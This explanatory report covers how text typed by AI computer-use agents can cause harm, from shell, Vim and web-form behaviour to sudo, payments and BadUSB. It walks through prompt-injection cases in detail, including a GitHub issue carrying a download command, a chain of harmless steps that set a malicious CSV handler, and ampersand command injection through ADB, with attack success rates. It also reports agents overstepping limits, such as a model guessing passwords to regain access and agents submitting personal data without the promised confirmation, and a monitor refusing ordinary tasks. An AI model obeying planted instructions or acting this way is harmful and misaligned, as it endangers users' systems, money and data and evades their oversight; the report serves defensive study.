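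Punctuation can change the result. If the first line began with "Don't", bash would treat the apostrophe as the start of a quoted string and keep reading input until the closing one. The delete command would become part of that string instead of running, so the folder would not be deleted.

Vim is a text editor in which letters produce text only in Insert mode. It starts in Normal mode, where nearly every letter is a command. Moolenaar, in *Vim Reference Manual*, lists the commands of each mode separately. If the note arrives in Normal mode, Vim handles the first line like this:

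| Keys | What Vim does |
|---|---|
| `D` | Deletes from the cursor to the end of the line |
| `e` `l` `e` | Moves to the end of a word, one character right, and to the end of a word again |
| `te` | Moves to just before the next "e" on the line |
| Space, `th`, `e`, space, `te` | Moves the cursor five more times, where it can |
| `s` | Deletes the character under the cursor and switches to Insert mode |
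| All remaining keys | Insert "t orders on Friday:" and the other two lines as text |

So the dangerous-looking command ends up as plain text in the file, while the capital D at the start of the note deletes part of a line. The online guide *Normal Mode* advises people who see text vanish like this to press Escape and then `u` for undo. Here they would need `u` twice, because Vim counts the deletion and the insertion as separate changes. A different note could do more harm, because a colon typed in Normal mode opens Vim's command line, which can overwrite files or start other programs.

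In a chat box, the note becomes three messages, so the colleague receives the delete command separately from the instruction to ask Dana.

The web form needs a closer look, because the browser may reject the first Enter and accept the second.

### What Enter does in a web form

Suppose the agent is filling in a supplier's order form on the web. The focus is in the "Street" field, and only the postcode is still empty. The first line of the note goes into "Street". When Enter follows, most browsers click the form's first submit button. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, a chapter of the HTML standard, calls this implicit submission.

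Before sending the form, the browser checks the fields. If the site requires a postcode and the field is empty, the browser reports the error, and the standard allows it to move the focus to that field. The note's second line would then go into the postcode field, and the second Enter would trigger another attempt to send the form. If the site doesn't check the format of postcodes, it receives an order with the street address "Delete the test orders on Friday:" and the postcode "rm -r test-orders". The last line of the note goes to whatever page loads next.

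The browser's check stops only the first attempt to submit the form, because the stray text then supplies the missing value. WHATWG warns that these checks exist to help users and are not "any kind of security mechanism".

Enter clicks the form's first submit button in the page's code, which isn't necessarily the largest or most important one. On a checkout page, that button may apply a voucher or place the order. If it is disabled, for instance until the user accepts the terms of sale, Enter doesn't submit the form. If the form has no submit button, Enter submits it only if it has at most one field of the usual text types.

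hidde.blog's *Form events when submitting with keyboard* notes that the browser produces a click event on the button before it submits the form. Any script that the site attached to the button therefore runs as well. This matters for supervision, because a defence that examines only the agent's mouse clicks, like the one Liu and colleagues tested, would not see this click.

### Letters that act as shortcuts

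Some web pages respond to single letters when no text field has the focus. *Keyboard shortcuts*, on hidde.blog, quotes a World Wide Web Consortium example of a mail program in which "k" moves between messages, "y" archives one and "m" mutes it. If an agent types text into such a page while no text field has the focus, the page treats any letters that are shortcuts as commands, without waiting for Enter.

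People who dictate to their computers already have this problem. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.4 Character Key Shortcuts (Level A)*, most speech software puts dictated text directly into a field, but a few programs turn it into synthetic key presses regardless of where the focus is. *Character key shortcuts*, from Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, gives the example of a user who spells out J-U-D-Y-C-H-E on a page that archives an email at the final "E". The first line of the note contains the letter "E" six times, so on a page with the same shortcut it could archive several emails, unless another letter moved the focus first.

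W3C's guideline asks websites to let users turn single-character shortcuts off, change them to include a key such as Ctrl, or limit them to the part of the page that has focus. Where a webmail site allows it, turning them off before an agent uses the account is an easy precaution.

### Pasted text and typed text in a shell

If the agent pastes the note into a terminal instead of typing it, bash will usually not run it straight away, because of a feature called bracketed paste. When this feature is on, the terminal sends one short code before the pasted text and another after it, according to a comment in source code hosted by CentOS. Readline, the library bash uses to edit the command line, inserts everything between the two codes as text. On the LibrePlanet mailing list (2024), Readline's maintainer explained that no character in the paste can then trigger an editing function. That includes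 line breaks, so the whole note stays on the command line until someone presses Enter.

Daniel Colascione's draft for the manual, discussed on the GNU mailing list (2014), gave the purpose of bracketed paste as "preventing inadvertent execution of pasted commands". *gnu readline 8.1* (2021) reports that the feature became the default only with that version. Some users objected because they were used to pasting several commands at once and seeing each one run. A discussion of the new default in Red Hat's bug tracker is titled *Pasting into bash is broken due to readline change*. A programmer sent a patch to the GNU mailing list (2022) that made line breaks in pasted text take effect immediately again, but conceded that this would remove the protection against unreviewed pastes.

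Typed text doesn't get this protection. A terminal can mark the start and end of a paste because it inserts the text itself. Typed text reaches the terminal one key at a time, with nothing to show that the keys belong together, so bash runs each line of the note as it arrives.

An agent that needs to put several lines into a shell should paste them, take a screenshot and only then press Enter. When bracketed paste is on, bash holds the pasted lines until it receives Enter. If the harness pastes the text and presses Enter in the same batch, bash runs all the lines without any review. Some programs that run in a terminal don't turn bracketed paste on, and a user can disable it with one line of configuration, so pasting can't guarantee a pause.

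### Administrator rights and remote sessions

Commands in a shell run with the user's rights. They can delete the user's documents or change the settings of most programs, but they normally cannot alter the operating system. To do that, Linux users put `sudo` in front of a command, which runs it with administrator rights after asking for a password.

After entering the password once, a user can run `sudo` without it for another five minutes by default, according to the manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*. The version of that page for an older Debian release gives 15 minutes. During that time, a typed line that begins with `sudo` runs with control of the whole machine as soon as Enter is pressed. By default this applies only to the terminal where the user entered the password, so a terminal that the agent has just opened would require it again. Running `sudo -k` before starting an agent ends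 the period early.

If `sudo` asks for a password while the agent is typing several lines, the next line may go into the password prompt. A line such as "Ask Dana first." would be a wrong password. Other prompts are easier to satisfy. A package manager waiting for a yes or no may accept "y" followed by Enter as permission to remove software.

A terminal may also be connected to another computer. Administrators commonly do this with SSH, a program that sends keystrokes to a shell on a remote server and displays its output. The window is on the local desktop, but the note's second line would delete a folder on the server, with the rights of the user's account there. The user has already logged in, so no password or key is needed. Restrictions on the local machine, such as a sandbox around the agent's own shell, don't apply on the server. The only visible difference may be the server's name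 in the shell prompt, which the harness has shrunk along with the rest of the screenshot.

### How far a purchase gets

On a shopping site, most of what a purchase needs may already be there before the agent types anything. The order then goes through these steps:

1. The browser sends the shop a cookie from an earlier login, so the shop treats the order as the user's.
2. The shop uses a stored card, or the browser fills in a saved one. In the HTML standard, WHATWG defines names for the fields that hold the card number, the expiry date and the security code, so that browsers can recognise them. Many browsers ask the user before they fill in a card.
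3. Enter clicks the button that places the order.
4. The shop or its payment company asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. The bank may require the user to confirm it in an app or enter a one-time code.

The fourth step, a second factor, is the first that requires something from outside the browser, and it works best if it never appears on the computer that the agent controls. It stops the agent if the confirmation goes to a phone that the agent can't operate. It does much less if the code arrives in an email account that is open on the same desktop, or in text messages that the phone forwards to the computer. The HTML standard has a field name for one-time codes, and Safari on a Mac can fill such fields with codes from the Messages app.

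Online purchases often go through without a second authentication factor. EU rules require two factors for most online card payments, but allow exceptions for payments of up to €30 within certain limits, payments that the bank or payment company rates as low-risk, and later subscription payments. The United States has no general requirement, so the card issuer and the shop decide. Purchases made with gift-card balances or store credit usually don't involve a bank.

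Business accounts may be the easiest to misuse. A supplier that invoices its customers monthly doesn't need a card at checkout, so the purchase skips the fourth step and the company owes the money once the supplier accepts the order. An office agent with access to such an account could order large quantities without triggering a bank's checks, unless the company or the supplier has set its own limit.

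Bank transfers are harder to make by accident. Banks tend to log users out after a few minutes of inactivity, and a transfer needs a recipient and an amount in the right fields. In Europe, a transfer to a new recipient generally requires a second factor, but the bank can exempt recipients on the user's trusted list and transfers between the user's own accounts at that bank. A stray Enter could still send an exempt transfer that the user had filled in but not yet checked.

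### Editors that run commands and shortcuts that open them

A tool that blocks typing into terminals can still reach a shell through a code editor. Visual Studio Code, for example, has a terminal panel inside its main window. If the user last clicked in that panel, the agent's note goes to the shell and its second line runs as a command. The compositor reports only that the editor is active.

Text typed into an ordinary file can also have effects later. Many editors can save changes automatically, so a stray note may be saved before anyone notices it. If the file is part of a website, a development server that watches the folder may rebuild the site within seconds and show an error to everyone using it. If the file is a shell script, the note's second line runs as a command the next time someone starts the script. In a shell's startup file, that line would run whenever a new terminal opened.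 Undo in the editor removes the text but doesn't reverse the effects of anything that has already run.

The agent can run commands even if no terminal is open, because desktops handle certain key combinations themselves, whichever window is active. On GNOME and KDE Plasma, Alt+F2 normally opens a box that runs a typed command, and on Ubuntu Ctrl+Alt+T opens a terminal. The wrtype examples on Docs.rs include Alt+Tab to switch windows and Ctrl+Shift+T to open a new terminal tab. A tool could check that a browser is active, send one of these desktop shortcuts, and then type the rest of its text into a different window.

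The note contains only letters, punctuation and Enter, so typing it can't open a launcher unless someone is holding a modifier key. Plain text and key combinations should therefore be treated separately. A tool that accepts only text can still do harm in the active window, but it is much less able to switch to another one. A tool that sends shortcuts should check the focus again after each one before it types.

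### BadUSB

Criminals have compromised computers with keystrokes alone, using USB devices that look like memory sticks but register as keyboards and start typing when plugged in. Researchers at SRLabs, a German security company, publicly described this type of attack, called BadUSB, in 2014, according to SecurityWeek.

The best-documented cases involve FIN7, a criminal group that mailed USB keystroke injection devices to American companies. Recorded Future's *FIN7 flash drives spread remote access trojan* mentions a case that Trustwave reported in March 2020. According to UCLA's notice *The FIN7 Cyber Actors Targeting US Businesses through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks*, the parcels sometimes contained teddy bears or gift cards and went to employees in personnel, IT or management. Later parcels appeared to come from Amazon or the US health department.

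The FBI's *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (2022) describes an attack in which a USB device registered as a keyboard and pressed Windows+R to open the Run dialog, a small box for starting programs. The device then typed a command that downloaded malware and ran it. This worked even on computers whose administrators had blocked USB storage, because Windows treated the device as a keyboard. The attackers went on to obtain administrator privileges and install ransomware.

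These cases show that keystrokes alone can be enough to break into a computer, though the attackers needed other malware for everything after the first command. We can't tell from these cases how reliable the method is, because the FBI doesn't report how many people plugged in a device or how often the typing failed.

A BadUSB device can't detect what is on the screen when it types. ITPro's *FBI warns of hackers mailing malicious USB sticks to businesses* describes its input as "pre-configured keystrokes". The command may go to the wrong place if the Run dialog opens too slowly or another window takes the focus, and it may arrive with the wrong letters if the computer uses a French keyboard layout. On a Linux desktop, Windows+R wouldn't normally open a Run dialog.

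An attack through an agent could work on many more desktops than a fixed script, because an agent can look at the screen and try again. If one shortcut fails, it can look for another launcher, and if a dialog appears, it can read the question before answering. The user has also already allowed the agent to type in the session, so an attacker who gained control of it wouldn't have to persuade anyone to plug in a device.

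However, the agent is easier to supervise than a USB keyboard, because the model may refuse a suspicious instruction and the harness can record or block any request. On Windows, a USB keyboard can also answer the prompt for administrator rights on the secure desktop, which the agent's injected keys can't reach. An agent on Linux that types through uinput has no comparable limit.

### Which mistakes can be undone

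The list below ranks the outcomes from easiest to hardest to reverse. The user can undo the first three without help if they have a backup of the deleted file, but undoing the last two depends on other people.

| Outcome | How to reverse it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stray text | Undo, or delete the text | Effects of an automatic save or build |
| Changed setting | Change it back | Anything that happened while it was wrong |
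| Deleted file | Restore a backup | Work done since the last backup, or everything if there is none |
| Payment | Cancel the order, or ask the shop or bank for the money back | Fees and delays; a bank transfer may be lost if the recipient refuses to return it |
| Sent message | Delete it before anyone reads it | Whatever the recipient has read or copied |

Messages rank below payments because the ranking measures only how completely the user can restore the earlier state. A shop can refund an order, but nobody can make a customer forget another customer's address once a stray message has revealed it. Most stray messages are merely embarrassing, though, and a large transfer to a stranger would usually do far more damage than a few words in the wrong chat.

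Reversing a mistake also requires someone to notice it. Someone will probably notice a missing folder or an unexpected charge eventually. A setting that shares a private folder with the whole company takes one click to correct, but it could go unnoticed for months because everything still works.

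## Where do harmful strings come from?

The user wrote the note containing the delete command, and the note did damage only when it arrived in the wrong window. Other strings are harmful from the start. An attacker can plant a command where the agent will read it, and the model may type it as if the user had asked for it. A badly written typing tool can run part of a text as a command before any window receives it. A model can also produce a harmful string without an attacker, for instance by inventing a missing detail or guessing a password.

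### From a bug report to a command

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers showed how a stranger's text can become a command on a programmer's computer. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes how they created a fake software library on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and posted an issue, a public report of a problem. The issue claimed that the library didn't work on Windows and gave a command that would supposedly reproduce the error but actually downloaded and ran an attack program.

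They then asked the demo release of Anthropic's computer-use agent to help resolve the open issues. The attack took four steps:

1. The agent opened the issue and received a screenshot of it.
2. The model read the command in the picture and treated it as part of the user's task.
3. The agent ran the command.
4. The attack program connected back to the attacker, who could then run further commands on the computer.

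NVIDIA writes that the agent used "the available tools" for the third step, so it may have used a shell tool instead of typing into a terminal window. The model had already made the important mistake when it accepted a stranger's text as an instruction. This was an early release, and Anthropic had warned users about prompt injection and told them to run it only in an isolated environment. The test shows how the attack works but provides little evidence about current models.

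The same issue didn't work on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor warned the user and refused to run the command. The researchers then hid the download inside a fake Python package and proposed adding that package to the library. When a user asked Cursor to review the proposal, it installed the package to test the change, and the installation ran the attack program. Cursor used a routine command to install the package, so a filter that looks for dangerous commands would probably not have blocked it.

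### Harmless strings that add up to an attack

An attacker can also get an agent to run code without a terminal. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) attacked Operator, then OpenAI's web agent, by planting a forum post that looked like a helpful tip. The post contained instructions to install a browser-based text editor and save files in a certain folder, with a screenshot showing the folder's path.

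The agent installed the editor, copied the path and created two files. One set which program the desktop would use to open CSV files, a common format for tables. The other defined that program as the attacker's command. The agent then downloaded a harmless table, such as a list of US states, and clicked on it. The desktop looked up the program for CSV files and ran the attacker's command.

No single step looked like an attack. The agent wrote text in an editor, saved it and opened a table. A tool that blocks typing into terminals would have allowed all three steps.

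The command ran inside the container that isolated Operator from other systems. OpenAI has since blocked access to sensitive folders and filtered the creation of such files. Jones and colleagues don't report a success rate. They found the same kinds of weakness in several other agents, which they don't name, so the problem probably wasn't specific to Operator.

An attacker often needs only to be able to post a comment. In one test, a user called "Booking" posted a comment on a travel site telling readers to book a cabin through a link. The link led to a malicious site that asked for personal details. The agent mistook the comment for guidance from the travel site, followed the link and prepared to act.

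### How often planted instructions work in 2026

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives results from Shade, an automated attack tool made by the security firm Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios and could improve its attacks on those same scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. These are the results for models with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

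| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |

A difference of one scenario out of 14 means little. Opus 4.8 lost one more scenario with the probes than without them. But the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is much too large to be noise.

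VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts.

A user who updates an agent can't assume that the new version resists prompt injections better than the old one. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi noted "some backsliding" on prompt injections and computer use in that version. He thought Anthropic had probably removed some of the relevant training because it encouraged dishonesty.

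The same card compares Claude with other companies' models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes for AI safety and several developers. It has 28 scenarios, which mix computer use with coding and other tools, and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. After 15 attempts, the chance that an attacker had succeeded was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models reached 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards, but tested the other models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

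The success rate of attacks on a model in one setting does not reliably predict the rate in another. In a test of browser agents with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards, compared with 0.82% in the computer-use test. Sonnet 5 was more vulnerable than Mythos 5 in the computer-use test but far less vulnerable in the browser test, where attacks on it succeeded 0.93% of the time.

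Opus 5's attack success rate in the browser test was 3.70%, and no attack succeeded with auto mode on, which combines the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. That is a very good result, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares the result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

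All these rates count attacks of any kind, so they don't reveal how many worked through typed text.

### Why a low rate per attempt still matters

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.54%, that chance would be about 66% over 200 attempts.

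In practice, the chance rises more slowly because every attack fails in some scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula gives 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

A low average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. Against Opus 5, the attack succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of these successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. The average is therefore a poor guide for a company whose agent does similar work.

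Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have a harder time than Shade, because they don't know the details of the agent they are attacking and repeated attempts may give them away. This is true of an attacker who targets one company, but Anthropic also points out that someone who plants text on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.54% of the time, text that the attacker wrote once takes over about 54 of them.

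The user may not notice a successful attack, because the agent often completes the user's task as well. *SIR* (2026) ran 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.6 using a self-improving attack system. The attack succeeded in 30, and in 27 of those the agent also completed the user's task. For Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both happened in 24% to 28% of cases. A correctly filled-in order form therefore doesn't show that the agent typed nothing else.

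### When the typing tool runs the text

Text can also do harm before it reaches the target program, because the software that sends it can run part of it by mistake.

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) tested five open-source frameworks that let an agent on a PC operate an Android phone. The PC controls the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that passes commands to a connected phone. To enter text, a framework typically runs an ADB command on the PC that ends with the text.

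Four of the frameworks simply joined the command and the text into one line and gave it to the PC's shell. Suppose the agent wants to enter the name of a customer, Smith&Sons. The line then looks like this:

```
adb shell input text Smith&Sons
```

In the usual shells on Windows and Linux, an ampersand separates two commands. The PC's shell sends "Smith" to the phone and then tries to run a program called "Sons" on the PC. The only results here are an error message and an incomplete name. If an attacker had chosen the text, the part after the ampersand could be the name of a real program.

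In the experiment, planted text on the phone's screen led the model to type a string that would start the Windows Calculator. The Calculator opened on the PC in all 20 trials with each of four frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA. The fifth framework, Open-AutoGLM, was immune because it first encodes the text in characters that have no special meaning for the shell.

The attack needs a malicious app on the phone. The app needs no access to the PC and only has to get its text into the agent's screenshots. One method is to cover the whole screen with a 98% transparent layer of text, which people normally can't see. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read such text in at least 18 of 20 trials. This part of the study tested only whether they could read a harmless sentence, not whether they would obey an instruction.

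Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the whole attack chain on AppAgent. The user asked the agent to send a message to Alice in the chat app WeChat. Before the PC fetched the screenshot from the phone, the malicious app edited the file to add an instruction to change the message. The model typed the new text, and the PC ran the second half of it as a command, which created a file.

The study shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. The attack requires the malicious app and a phone with its debugging connection switched on. The frameworks also require that connection. The Hacker News checked the frameworks' code on 17 July 2026 and found that it still contained the faulty calls. AppAgent's current version removes spaces and single quotes from the text but leaves ampersands and semicolons. Zhang told the site that the maintainers hadn't replied to the team's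 emails.

A focus check does not protect against this flaw, because the shell runs the text before any window receives it. The command runs regardless of which window is active, even if no terminal is open. It also runs on the machine with the harness, which may not be the machine the agent is operating. Some users put the agent's desktop in a virtual machine to contain its mistakes and run the harness outside it. In that setup, a string on the virtual machine's screen could cause a command to run on the real computer.

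Desktop harnesses can easily have the same flaw, because many of them start xdotool, ydotool or wtype as a separate program and pass it the text. Anthropic's 2024 reference implementation runs xdotool through a shell, but it quotes the text of a typing action first so that the shell doesn't interpret it. A developer who reviews a harness should check every value that comes from the model, including the names of key combinations, because a single unquoted value is enough to create the flaw.

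The safer fix, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, is to pass the program a list of separate arguments. No shell then reads the text, so it doesn't need quoting. This doesn't help if the typing program has its own command language. dotool, for example, reads one instruction per line, and typing text is only one of the instructions it accepts. If a harness passed it several lines of text unchanged, dotool would presumably treat the second line as a new instruction.

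Similar flaws have appeared in agent software that doesn't type. The Hacker News reports that in May 2026 Microsoft described two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, in which the model's output reached a shell. Microsoft has fixed them.

The Android study also includes attacks that steal text. In one, the malicious app waited for WeChat to open and covered it with a fake login page. All five agents typed the user's login details into the fake page, in all 100 trials. Another attack intercepted text that the agent's framework was sending to the phone's keyboard. Some frameworks send this text as a broadcast, a message that any app can sign up to receive. With the three frameworks that did this, the malicious app captured the text in every trial without any permission.

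### When the user's request is harmless

An agent can also do harm while carrying out an innocent request. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 such requests by hand for an Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine. In 159 of them, the danger is already on the screen, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, it comes from what the agent does, such as forwarding a document that contains confidential passwords.

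The researchers judged harm by its outcome. They counted an agent as safe if it only opened a phishing page, but not if it submitted personal details there. Their definition covers damage to security, privacy or data, and anything that would break a typical acceptable-use policy. One agent recognised a gambling site and still wrote a guide to betting strategies for it. This counts the same as leaking a password, though some readers will find it much less serious.

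Each agent attempted every task three times, and an attack counted as successful if any of the three runs was harmful. Attacks succeeded on more than 90% of tasks for most of the agents, compared with 73.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, the safest model in the study.

The rates count a task as harmful if any of its three runs did harm, so they are higher than what a user would see on one attempt. In the published figures, Opus 4.5 did harm at least once in 144 tasks (48%), and in 89 of those it did harm all three times. The other 55 had one or two harmful runs each, so between about 36% and 42% of all 900 runs were harmful. That is still very high for requests that contain nothing harmful.

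"Attack success" is also a slightly misleading name, because the tasks mix attacks with mistakes. A phishing page involves an attacker even if the user's request is innocent. The 141 tasks where the agent's own actions cause the harm are closer to mistakes without an attacker, although they include malicious scripts. On these tasks, the attack success rate was 62.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 40.4% for Opus 4.5.

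Some of the failures look like careless mistakes that a busy programmer might also make. In 13 tasks, the agent had to set up a software project that contained a harmful script. Both Claude models followed the project's instructions and ran the script without ever reading its code, and Opus 4.5 caused harm in nine of these tasks.

How a system divides work between models can make this worse. In one task, an email asked the user to run an attached script. Sonnet 4.5 on its own recognised the email as phishing and refused. In a system called CoAct-1, one model plans the task and passes small steps to another that operates the screen. When Sonnet 4.5 operated the screen and received only these steps, it downloaded the script and ran it. With GPT-5 as the planner and Sonnet 4.5 at the screen, the overall rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%.

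Ding and colleagues tested this explanation on 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had refused when it worked alone. The model did harm in 27.9% of them when given the original request again, and in 79.1% when given the planner's list of steps instead. A step such as "type the username" looks harmless by itself. Any program that checks typing requests one at a time has the same difficulty, because it receives the string without the reason for it.

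Models that refused nearly always did so at the first step and rarely reconsidered later. This is risky for an agent that types, because the dangerous page or prompt may not appear until many steps into the task.

Simple remedies helped only partly. On 50 of the tasks in which Opus 4.5 had always done harm, telling it to look out for harmful actions cut its rate of harm to 50%. The same instruction made no difference to EvoCUA-8B, a small open model. MirrorGuard, a program that monitors an agent's reasoning and corrects it, cut EvoCUA-8B's rate from 100% to 24% on the same tasks. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks in another benchmark, which would make it hard to use every day.

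The Claude models in this study were several versions old by the summer of 2026. Injection rates have fallen steeply since then, which gives some reason to hope that newer models do better here too, but resisting a planted instruction is a different skill from noticing that a normal request has become dangerous.

### Goals that override caution

A capable model may carry on because of what Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, call "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in the context. Their benchmark has 90 tasks of three kinds. Some require the agent to take the context into account, some leave out information so that the agent has to make an assumption or ask, and the rest have contradictory or impossible goals.

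The delivery form illustrates the second kind. If the user forgot to give a postcode, a careful agent would ask for it, but a blindly goal-directed one would make up a plausible postcode and submit the order. Nobody planted the string and no filter would block it, but the parcel would go to the wrong place.

The 2025 version of *Just Do It!?* reports consistently high rates of this behaviour in all nine models tested. Smaller models seemed safer only because they often failed to finish what they had started. The benchmark therefore measures the intention to do something unwise separately from its completion. A test that counted only completed harm would make a weak model look cautious, even though it might become more dangerous as it improved.

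Shayegani and colleagues describe three ways the models failed. Some concentrated on how to carry out an action without considering whether they should. Some reasoned correctly and then did something else. Others recognised a problem but justified going ahead because the user had asked for it. Telling the models to reflect or to consider the context reduced the behaviour only a little. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss the second failure, because the reasoning is correct.

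Jones and colleagues saw something similar when they told the agent to fill in a form "ASAP" while a text file on the screen showed the user's name and phone number. The agent copied these details into the form and sometimes submitted them, although it had said it would ask for confirmation first.

Newer models still occasionally produce harmful strings that come from neither the user nor an attacker. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes an early version that accidentally lost its login to a service during an evaluation. To finish its task, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, which were the harmful strings in this case, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to use a service illegitimately only very rarely.

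### Losses outside tests

Injected keystrokes have caused real losses, as FIN7's USB attacks did, but no AI agent was involved in those cases.

The attacks on agents described above were all tests. NVIDIA attacked systems to demonstrate a weakness, as did Jones and colleagues. Zhang told The Hacker News that his team had no evidence of anyone using its techniques outside a controlled setting, but his statement covers only the Android attacks, and people who develop an attack might not hear if others used it.

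Real losses of this kind would also be hard to count. Jones and colleagues point out that websites and other systems usually can't distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, because both use the same login. If an agent messaged the wrong customer or ordered the wrong goods, the shop's records would show only the user's name, and the user might well think it was their own mistake. The harness could settle the question by logging every string it typed, along with the time and the active window. But the log would also contain every password the agent had entered, so the harness would have to leave those out or encrypt the file.

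## What do confirmations, app limits and fixed plans prevent?

A log of typed strings helps only after something has gone wrong. To prevent mistakes while leaving the agent on the user's own desktop, developers can make the agent ask for confirmation before it acts, limit which apps it may control, or filter what it types. They can also have a model write the whole plan before the agent looks at the screen. Most of these measures help against typing the wrong text or typing into the wrong window, but not much against both.

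### Asking the user first

When Gemini requests a click or a keystroke through Google's developer interface, Google may attach a `safety_decision` that classifies the action as allowed, blocked or `require_confirmation`. If confirmation is required, the developer's application must ask the user before it carries out the action. Gemini 3 models also return an `intent`, the reason for the action, which the application could show with the confirmation request.

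The signal has no effect unless the developer's code acts on it, because code that ignores the signal can still run the action. Developers can also switch off some of Google's safety policies. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, this doesn't guarantee that the confirmation requests stop, so applications still have to handle them.

OpenAI's earlier preview model returned a list called `pending_safety_checks`, which the developer's application had to acknowledge. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user”*, a developer reported that the model returned a message that it was confirming an action with the user, but the list was empty, so the application had no check to acknowledge. The action was only a screenshot. OpenAI says only that the agent in the Codex app may ask before taking sensitive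 or disruptive actions.

Anthropic's developer documentation leaves the application to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Claude often returns several actions together, such as a click, some text and a press of Enter, and one batch can complete a multistep action. Anthropic therefore tells developers to ask before each consequential action. If the application asked only about the first click on a delivery form, approving that click would also approve the Enter keypress that submits the form.

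Confirmation works best against an obviously planted command. A user who asked the agent to enter a delivery address has good reason to refuse `rm -r test-orders`. Confirmation works less well when the harmful string looks like part of the task. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm far more often when it received a list of small steps instead of the original request. A person who approves one string at a time similarly sees each step with little context.

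### Approving a string doesn't fix its destination

Suppose the harness shows the prompt "Type '12 Queen Street'?" and the user clicks "Allow" because the address is correct. The user has approved the text but not the window, so the address can still go to a customer if a chat window has focus when the keystrokes arrive.

Asking the user to confirm can make this error more likely. Like the portal's permission dialog, the confirmation box takes the focus, which may not return to the form afterwards. Other windows can also open while the agent waits for an answer. At the invented rate used earlier, a 20-second wait raises the chance of a focus change between the screenshot and the typing from about 2.1% to 8.5%.

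A better question would also name the window: "Type '12 Queen Street' into Supplier Orders?" The harness would store that window's identifier with the approval. After the user answers, it would return the focus to that window and check it, as computer-use-linux does after a permission dialog. If another window had the focus, the approval would no longer be valid.

### Who can answer the question

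An injected Enter may press "Allow" in a confirmation box on the agent's own desktop, just as it may in the portal's dialog. A harness can prevent the simplest case by sending no keys until it has an answer. That doesn't stop a second agent or another program with access to uinput from pressing Enter.

On Windows, the box could check for the mark on injected keys, but on Wayland it has no such mark to check.

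Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the agent away from its own controls. Codex can't approve the system's security prompts. It also can't operate its own window, because OpenAI says doing so could bypass its security policies. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the same blocks for the Windows version. When a user starts Claude from a terminal, Anthropic leaves that terminal out of the screenshots, so the prompts in it don't reach the model. Pressing Esc stops the agent, and Anthropic's software intercepts the key so that a planted instruction can't use it to close a dialog.

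It is safest to ask the user for confirmation on a device the agent can't operate, such as a phone, as banks do with a second factor. Users can then also answer when they are away from their desk. According to Vaughan, Codex can work on a locked Mac by unlocking the display during its turns and locking it again when someone uses the machine. OpenAI still advises users to stay present for payments and account settings, which is sensible as long as the app's questions appear on the computer itself.

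### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless actions tend to stop reading the confirmation prompts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this habituation and warns that developers may "simply approve potentially risky actions without reviewing them". NVIDIA bases its guidance on the experience of its own security testers and gives no figures, so it's unclear how large the effect is.

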